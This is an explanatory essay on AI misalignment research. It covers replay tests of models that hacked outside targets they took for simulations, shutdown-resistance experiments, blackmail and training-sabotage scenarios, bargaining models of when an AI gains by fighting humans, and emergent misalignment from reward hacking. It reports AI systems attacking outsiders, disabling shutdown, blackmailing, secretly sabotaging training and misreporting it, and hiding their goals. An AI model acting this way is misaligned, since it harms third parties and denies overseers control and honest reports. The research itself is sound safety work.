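Mythos 5 reacted very differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, it said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with signs of a real system, compared with about 11% without them. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. It abandoned the original plan every time only when a line of text explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

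A completely indifferent agent, with h at 0, would have ignored that line too. Mythos 5 acted more like an agent with a low h, which stops only when almost certain of doing harm. It may instead have learned not to attack real targets, but kept finding reasons to think that its target wasn't real. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the target as real for only 1% of its actions.

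In a further test, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This difference is hard to explain by any value of h, because the same reminder was still in the model's context and a maximiser should have given it the same weight. The model seems to have continued partly because it was already doing so, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

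The internal research model's decision to stop may also have been lucky. In replays from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If its chance of stopping had been the same and independent for every ten actions, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200. But if a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, the attack might have lasted much longer.

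These tests are more informative than the models' own explanations. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the model was told that its operators would not read the answer. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak evidence of doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive. The replays are also limited because they start in the middle of a harmful run, and the model may simply continue what it finds there.

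Anthropic was also judging its own models. It has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, for eight weeks at first, with access to the transcripts and staff.

### How often models do this

Seven runs are too few to show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but probably few of those runs gave a model both a reason and an opportunity to attack outsiders. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, but Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident.

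Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that reproduced behaviour from its own incidents and the institute's. In these exercises, the only solution lay outside the systems the model had permission to attack. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

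The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. In programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Another AI system ran the simulations and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so none of these figures estimates how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. In every run of the hacking exercise that involved severe harm, the model had also said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The exercise therefore can't distinguish a model that would harm real people from one that had recognised the simulation. But a model that treats anything as permissible in a simulation is still dangerous if it can't reliably recognise one, as the original incidents showed.

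Anthropic also recreated a simple version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its public models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to reward-hack did so in 38% of runs. Other training reduced biased reasoning. Partway through its training, Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, and the finished model scored about 4.1. Researchers trained a copy from the same point with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, including some impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. That copy scored about 2.8. So an impossible task doesn't lead every capable model to attack, and what training has rewarded makes a large difference.

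### Models that prevented their own shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, which also ran the chess experiment, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script and went on working. A few did this even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

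The library agent would have done the same if it risked nothing. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had received conflicting instructions. The models were told to complete the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, but not which instruction mattered more. When the two researchers told the models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

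This is good evidence that those models weren't resisting in order to survive, since an agent with that goal would have had the same reason to resist under the clearer instructions. It is also evidence that the instructions determined what counted as success for them, rather than a fixed objective of solving as many problems as possible, because an agent with that objective would have treated the new sentence as another obstacle.

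The result doesn't make the original behaviour harmless. Under both Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation and the instrumental one, the models disabled the switch to finish their work. People often give unclear instructions, and an agent that settles every ambiguity in favour of the task will sometimes work against them. In later tests, Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it came in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers set a model's standing rules. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because developers expect those rules to carry more weight.

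### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

Anthropic researchers and colleagues tested more extreme conflicts in 2025. In their best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Some did so when they faced replacement but the company's plans did not conflict with the goal in their instructions.

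The model used blackmail to stay in operation, so this was conflict rather than hostility. The scenario was also highly artificial, because it showed the model the damaging secret and removed most of the gentler alternatives. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. A year later, Mythos 5 instead used the idea of a simulation to excuse its attacks. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore make a result look better or worse than its behaviour in the real world.

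Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also describe a similar act outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained a free software library rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him. By their account, the agent was trying to make him change his mind and accept the code, though someone who read only the attack could easily have thought the agent was hostile.

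For a new study, researchers searched for failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI company was about to train a model in a way that might remove the model's ability to say it withdrew consent. The agent running the experiment had objected, and the project leader had overruled it. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the agent, it interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of those. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it reported a successful experiment and admitted interfering only when the project leader asked detailed questions.

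Gemini was working against its task here, not trying too hard to complete it. It wanted to preserve another model's ability to object, and this involved no wish for power or to harm anyone. But the scenario had supplied much of this motive. Gemini began by reading old messages in which it had supposedly already objected, and its instructions presented it as effectively the project's technical leader. The runs don't show whether it would have raised the same objection on its own.

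Other models tended to interfere openly or not at all. Claude Opus 4.6 stepped in without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to conceal its interference, and it did so once. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they had developed the scenario by testing it repeatedly on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

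In 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

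## When a maximiser's goal brings it into conflict with people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have an opponent the way a chess program does. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no deal can leave both players better off if they agree about their chances.

Most objectives don't involve an opponent. The library agent scores a point for a finished catalogue, which the staff also want. The staff want their computer back in the evenings too, but both goals can be met if the agent works by day. An indifferent maximiser therefore acts against people only if its situation makes doing so useful for its goal. Writers on AI risk have proposed two causes: people hold resources that the agent could use, and people may stop the agent or change its goal.

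### Resources and interference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the best-known statement of the argument about resources. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ..." (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagined a machine that could rebuild matter molecule by molecule, and could therefore rearrange the solar system to suit its goal without armies, blackmail or economic pressure. People would die as a side effect unless the machine took account of what this did to them.

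The argument works better for land, electricity and computers than for the atoms in human bodies, because the ground is a better source of atoms. In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky said that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, which is whatever the agent could have made with the same materials. Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AI systems are not "automatically nice".

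A maximiser can come into conflict with people who try to stop it. In Omohundro's example, a roboticist keeps trying to unplug a chess robot. Bostrom, whom Gallow quotes, gives two causes of conflict with a machine that only calculates digits of π. People might threaten it, and they are certainly physical resources it could use.

People can be in a maximiser's way because they occupy resources it could use or because they could switch it off, and either cause can exist without the other. A village above a copper deposit is in the way of a mining agent even if nobody there could switch it off, and so is an engineer who has a switch but owns nothing the agent could use. If people promised never to touch the switch and the agent believed them, the engineer would be safer, but the village would not, because it would still be above the copper.

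Neither cause makes an attack inevitable. Omohundro listed trade first among the ways a system might get resources from others, before manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Gallow points out that a billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to earn it because he might fail and values the time it would take more than the money.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are much more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls this thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity,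 and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. A maximiser would also have to estimate its chance of success, which helps determine whether fighting is worthwhile.

### When fighting pays

Suppose an agent and a group of people share resources worth 100 units, of which the agent gets 60 and the people get 40. If the agent fights for everything, it gets all 100 with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Either way, it loses 20 units by fighting. The expected value of fighting is 100p − 20, which is more than 60 only if p is above 0.8. An agent with a 75% chance of winning should leave people alone, even if it gives their interests no weight.

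| What changes | Value of sharing | Cost of fighting | The agent fights if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 0.80 |
| People offer it a larger share | 70 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Trade with people adds 15 to what it gets in peace | 75 | 20 | 0.95 |
| It grows stronger and can fight more cheaply | 60 | 5 | 0.65 |
| There is a 25% chance that people will later switch it off, so that it loses its share | 45 | 20 | 0.65 |

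If trade adds 20 or more, the agent has no reason to fight even when it is certain to win. As the agent's lead in strength grows, fighting becomes more attractive, because p rises and the threshold it has to pass falls. Fear of interference can also make an agent fight when it would otherwise share, even if its strength stays the same. With p at 0.7, the agent shares if it trusts people to leave it running, but fights if it sees a 25% risk that they will switch it off.

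The people face a similar choice. If they also lose 20 by fighting, then fighting is worth 100(1 − p) − 20 to them, which is more than their 40 only if p is below 0.4. When p is between 0.4 and 0.8, neither side has a reason to attack.

Outside that range, the two sides can still avoid a fight by dividing the resources differently. With p at 0.9, fighting is worth 70 to the agent and −10 to the people, so both would prefer to split the resources 75 to 25. Some split is better for both sides than fighting at any value of p, because a fight uses up 40 of the 100 units.

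In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies a version of what political scientists call the bargaining model of war, in which war destroys part of what the winner gets. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% of the total from fighting. A peace deal can give each side that much and still have 20% left to divide. Most conflicts between people end without violence because violence wastes so much, so Goldstein looks for reasons AI systems and people might fail to reach a deal.

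### Why a deal might fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.9 and so wants at least 70, while the people put p at 0.2 and think fighting would be worth 60 to them. No division of 100 units can satisfy both. Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be common. Test scores can't be converted into odds of victory, neither side would have an earlier war to learn from, and both could gain by bluffing. Many people may also assume that a machine will always obey, and see no need to bargain with it.

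A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds but expect them to change. Suppose p is 0.5 today and everyone expects it to be 0.95 next year. The people can expect 30 from fighting today, less than the 40 they get from sharing. But next year the agent could expect 75 from fighting, so the people could keep at most 25. They therefore do better by attacking now. The agent can predict this and may strike first if that improves its chances.

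Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because its capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps. The agent could prevent the war by promising not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

An agreement about an off switch has the same weakness. Suppose the agent accepts an off switch in return for a larger share, 70. If the switch cuts the agent's chance of winning a fight to 0.1, fighting becomes worth 70 to the people, while the deal leaves them only 30. The people would gain by breaking the deal, so an agent that foresees this won't agree to it. Goldstein compares this to two countries bargaining over high ground that would give its owner a military advantage. To make deals easier, he recommends measuring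 AI capabilities more carefully and capping their growth.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Omohundro wanted AI systems to have cooperative goals, but he also proposed laws to restrain them, like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the threat of punishment would not be enough. Under present law, a company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them. It would replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. A capable system would expect this, and would expect the police and the courts to side with the company, so it would have a reason to act against anyone who might help the company. The threat of punishment would do little to deter the system, because it would already expect people to destroy it if they could.

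Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with the following scores. An attack here means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends on their assumption that attackers have an advantage. In the bargaining example, an agent with even odds had no reason to attack.

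They consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted, but find that this would prevent an attack only under some assumptions about the scores. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right once it became a burden. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems own property, make ordinary contracts and sue for damages. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack, but the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001.

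This calculation gives distant exchanges the same weight as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but with enough discounting, no number is enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction γ of the one before, all future exchanges together are worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an agent that values next year less than about 80% as much as this year would gain more from a surprise attack than from trading for ever.

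Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that for trade to discourage attack, it must also have no known end. If both sides know which exchange will be the last, neither has future trade to lose by attacking then, and each has a reason to attack first.

Even if trade has no known end, peace depends on each side trusting the other. Suppose future trade is worth V to each side, and one side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability x. Peace is then worth xV. Attacking is worth 5,000 if the other side keeps the peace and 1,000 if it doesn't, or 5,000x + 1,000(1 − x) on average. Peace is better if x is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). When V is 5,001, each side has to be about 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace, but when V is 14,000, just over 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights for AIs would build this trust by showing that people intend to go on trading.

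Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is limited evidence about AI, because people need similar things to live and can seldom take everything from one another without heavy losses of their own. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems some rights, but not the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights could quickly upset the balance of power.

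### Trading compared with taking

Trade in services lasts only while people can do something useful for the AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could be useful even to an AI that does everything better than they do, because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone less skilled if your own time is worth more elsewhere. They imagine an AI that aims to find as many prime numbers as possible and needs someone to maintain its servers.

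Suppose the maintenance would take 10 hours of computing, and the AI could find 5 primes in each of those hours. Hiring people to do it would let the AI find 50 more primes, so it should be willing to offer any payment that reduces its total by less than 50. If it became ten times better at finding primes, hiring them would let it find 500 more. People's work can therefore become more valuable to the AI as the AI improves.

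An AI can gain by hiring people only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People can live without computer chips, so an AI short of chips may gain by hiring them. But they can't live without energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an online post, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but does not guarantee wages high enough to live on. It compares people to horses, of which there are fewer now than in the past.

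*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, another online essay, argues that a superintelligent machine would not leave people some sunlight, either as a gift or in trade, even though they would be asking for only about half a billionth of its income. The essay compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for the same fraction of his $170 billion, about $77, which it says he would not give a stranger. The stranger couldn't get $77 by selling him a cookie either, even if the cookie were worth more than that to him, because he could buy one for less elsewhere.

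The prime-finding AI may have a third choice besides hiring people and just doing the maintenance itself. It could do the maintenance and also take the land and power that keep the workers alive. Suppose these would let it find 80 more primes. Taking them would then be worth at least 30 primes more than hiring the workers, so it would hire them only if taking their land lost it more primes than that difference. Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than not trading, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking the other side's resources.

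How much people can keep therefore depends on how much the agent would lose by taking it from them. If the agent in the bargaining example is certain to win, fighting is worth 80 to it, so people can keep at most 20, the amount the agent would lose by fighting. If that loss falls to 1, they can keep at most 1. Sometimes sparing people is what takes effort. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, and would lose some power by doing so.

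Laws don't change this calculation for an agent that can defeat the courts and the police. Salib and Goldstein agree that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. Goldstein says that his model of war doesn't apply to such an AI, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. But Salib and Goldstein think that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong before it could ignore what it would lose in a war. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and killed them before they could destroy those things themselves. The machine Yudkowsky described in 2008 would be strong enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how powerful AI will become while it still has the wrong goals. The answer also determines how much Tarsney's result about near-absolute power can predict.

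Even without courts or contracts, a maximiser might spare people because it could need them later. Gallow found a bias towards actions that leave an agent more choices later. If people provide some of those choices, an agent that removed people would lose them. Suppose removing people would gain an agent 3 units, but there is a 10% chance that they will later be worth 50 to it. Keeping them is worth 5 on average, which is more than 3, so the agent keeps them. This protects people only while the agent is unsure whether it will need them, and only if waiting is safe. If the agent thinks they may switch it off in the meantime, the same calculation can favour removing them.

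### Modest goals, rival agents and human welfare

The agent in the bargaining example can always use more resources, but many goals require few resources. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the milk.

A modest goal can remove an agent's reason to fight over resources, but the agent may still have a reason to fight over its off switch. Suppose the bargaining agent needs 50 units to complete its goal and has no use for more. Sharing gives it 60, so it has nothing to gain by fighting for the rest. But suppose the library agent has a 92% chance of finishing its catalogue if it leaves people able to switch it off. Fighting to end all interference is then worthwhile if the agent's chance of winning is above 92%.

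The outcome also depends on the number of agents. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player, partly because copies of one system might share a goal and act together. Agents with different goals might instead protect people from other agents. If one agent robs people and gets away with it, it may rob a second agent next, so the second agent has a reason to help defend people. If that help cuts the first agent's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7, the first agent no longer gains by fighting. But the second agent could also join the attack for a share of the winnings, or do people's work more cheaply and leave them with nothing to sell.

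A group of agents would not need a government to fight people. Goldstein points out that loosely coordinated groups can fight civil wars, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together within a week. Agents could also fight people without having the wrong goals. If two hostile groups of people each built an AI that served them faithfully, each AI would be in conflict with the other group.

Finally, the agent may give some weight to human welfare, and a fairly small weight can prevent a fight over 100 units. Suppose its objective subtracts h points for the harm a fight would do to people. In the original example, it then fights only if p is above 0.8 + h/100. If h is 20 or more, it never fights, even when victory is certain.

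The same weight may be too small when more is at stake. If the resources, the shares and the cost of fighting were all ten times as large, an agent that was certain to win would gain 200 by fighting instead of sharing, and a penalty of 20 would no longer stop it. Thorstad described this swamping with paperclips. The penalty has to grow with the agent's opportunities if it is to keep protecting people.

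## Hostility that models learn in training

The bargaining agent fights only when fighting gets it more resources. Its objective gives harm to people no weight or a negative weight. Training could also produce a model that gives harm a positive weight, even if nobody intended it. Since 2025, researchers have found that teaching a language model one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one at odds with the values its developers intended.

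### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, in an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained the finished model further on a set of examples. In each example, a user asks for help with programming, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't request, without mentioning the flaw. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write answers like those in the examples, so GPT-4o learned to write insecure code.

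The researchers then asked it eight open questions on other subjects, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The share rose to 65% when the prompt resembled a programming task. Models trained in this way praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

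Betley's team also trained two sets of control models. One set learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither set became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second set learned from the same answers as the models in the main experiment, so learning to write insecure code can't by itself explain the change. Betley's team suggested that the request gave the model an innocent explanation for the code.

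Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes.

### When the bad conduct is cheating

Unlike insecure code, which can hurt the person who uses it, a lot of reward hacking is harmless. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant cheats on harmless tasks. Some of the models then behaved badly in other ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reproduced the result with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Fine-tuning on very similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect.

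In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' values.

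The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes two cases in which the model deceived people, though nobody had trained it to. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should hide this, then gave a harmless-sounding answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

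Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misalignment in chat, but as much as 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

A small amount of cheating may be enough to start this process. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models learned to cheat when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

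### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop this spread. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and they remove the instruction when they use the model. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters picks up both habits. If every training example begins with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model still writes in capitals once the instruction is removed, but in English. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

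The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction telling the model that it was a "malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers than one fine-tuned without it. An instruction that mentioned code but not flaws made no difference, so adding text to the examples was not enough by itself.

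MacDiarmid's team told a model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Strict warnings against cheating increased this misalignment.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently confirmed the effect of permission. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests were incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In some runs, they added to the prompt that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. As a control, they trained other models on a version with the loopholes closed.

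They then ran the models through about a hundred varied scenarios and two longer tests. In one of the longer tests, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In the other, it was a trading assistant that could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

| Training | Learned to cheat | Wider misalignment |
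|---|---|---|
| Loopholes open, no permission to cheat | Yes | Increased |
| Loopholes open, permission to cheat | Yes | Close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
| Loopholes closed | No | No such increase |

The first two rows suggest that pressure towards a badly chosen score is not enough by itself to make a model hostile. The models in both rows earned reward for passing the same tests, and both learned to cheat on them, but they did not change in the same way. The difference was a short statement about what cheating meant, so the model's attitude depended on the meaning of the act as well as on the score.

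The two training runs differed in more than permission to cheat. A model with permission may try cheating sooner and so learn from different attempts. This probably doesn't explain the result, because in this set-up training has almost no further effect on a model once nearly all of its attempts succeed. The original experiment with insecure code doesn't have this problem, because the main models and the teaching control learned from the same answers.

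Giving a model permission to cheat also does not stop it from cheating, and a model can do serious damage by cheating without any hostility, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Some versions of the method do prevent cheating. In one described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating, with prompts that asked it to cheat, and the model did not learn to cheat. Those examples were fixed in advance, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model each time it finds a way to cheat.

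### Whether permission removes the misalignment or hides it

A model that seems harmless might have learned to misbehave only when something reminds it of its training. Dubiński and colleagues found many cases of this. GPT-4.1 models from the teaching control gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class. For models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero in both conditions.

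The same researchers trained a model on data that included 90 questions in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Hitler's life, such as Wagner for his favourite composer. When asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained other models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often made them claim to be Hitler too.

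*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that most strongly revive the behaviour tend to produce network activity similar to that produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than its wording does, so developers can't find all the dangerous prompts by looking for sentences that resemble the instruction.

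Mixing in harmless examples can also hide misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was 25%.

Dubiński and colleagues used fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and uses written reasoning, and both features seem to make hidden misalignment less common. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the training instruction later brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the examples was associated with a fall from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's result may therefore be more robust than these experiments suggest, but a clean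 result on standard questions does not prove that the misalignment has gone.

These findings make inoculation a less reliable safeguard. But they don't support the idea that the score alone determines a model's attitude, because here too the attitude changes with the context while the training stays the same.

### Characters learned from human text

The leading explanation is the persona selection model, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises. By learning to predict enormous amounts of text, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user fits a malicious or subversive character better than it fits a competent assistant, so training on such code shifts the model towards that character. The model then also answers questions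 about money or medicine in that character.

A small calculation shows why permission to cheat would matter. Suppose a model assigns a 99% chance that the character it is playing in a conversation is helpful and a 1% chance that it is malicious. The model is then given one example in which the assistant cheats. How much this changes the odds depends on how much more likely the malicious character was than the helpful one to cheat in that situation.

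| What the prompt says about cheating | Helpful character cheats | Malicious character cheats | Chance of the malicious character after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is allowed | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| Nothing | 2% | 80% | 29% |
| It is strictly forbidden | 0.1% | 80% | 89% |

These numbers are invented, and training adjusts millions of parameters instead of calculating odds. But MacDiarmid's team found the same order, with the least misalignment after permission and the most after strict warnings.

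In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned examples. Fine-tuning strengthened internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in normal models, up to 62% of answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models made their behaviour almost normal again. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

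This makes it likely that the features help cause the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they form a single character with stable aims. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two rival explanations that don't involve a character. In one, a network stores related features close together, so training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours. In the other, fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more readily and also treat its prompts as having hostile intent. *Persona-Model Collapse* suggests that training may also damage the model's ability to keep any character consistent. If that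 is right, some misaligned answers result from this damage rather than from a new attitude.

Training on harmless but unusual tastes is a difficult case for all of these accounts. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on unusual tastes, similar to the 4.01% another team had reported after training on harmful code. The paper takes this as evidence that malicious examples aren't necessary to cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nevertheless perceives ill will in such answers, and the instruction about an evil assistant did reduce the effect. But their explanation is hard to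 prove wrong if even a harmless taste can count as malicious.

Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could change what cheating means to a model before it learns to cheat. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then described cheating favourably, even in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

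*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) says that MacDiarmid's team had removed the misalignment with broadly similar documents, so the outcome may depend on the model, the documents or the amount of training. Jose and Stastny also created a new association by training Llama on documents that linked cheating to an ethics that judges acts by their results. When Llama then learned to cheat, its moral answers moved towards that ethics. They conclude that documents can add a connection more easily than break one the model has already learned from human writing. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how it will change when it learns to cheat.

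### Attempts to repeat the results

Reward hacking does not always lead to broad misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt included hints, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. In the most misaligned runs, the overall misalignment score was only 4.0 to 6.4%. Much of that came from the trading assistant test, in which one model framed the colleague in 27% of attempts. Misalignment hardly increased in the largest model.

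When the team described the hacks in invented documents instead of the prompt, one small model framed the colleague in 65% of attempts but misbehaved at most 5.5% of the time in each of the three other tests. A model can therefore be very likely to misbehave in one way without often misbehaving in others.

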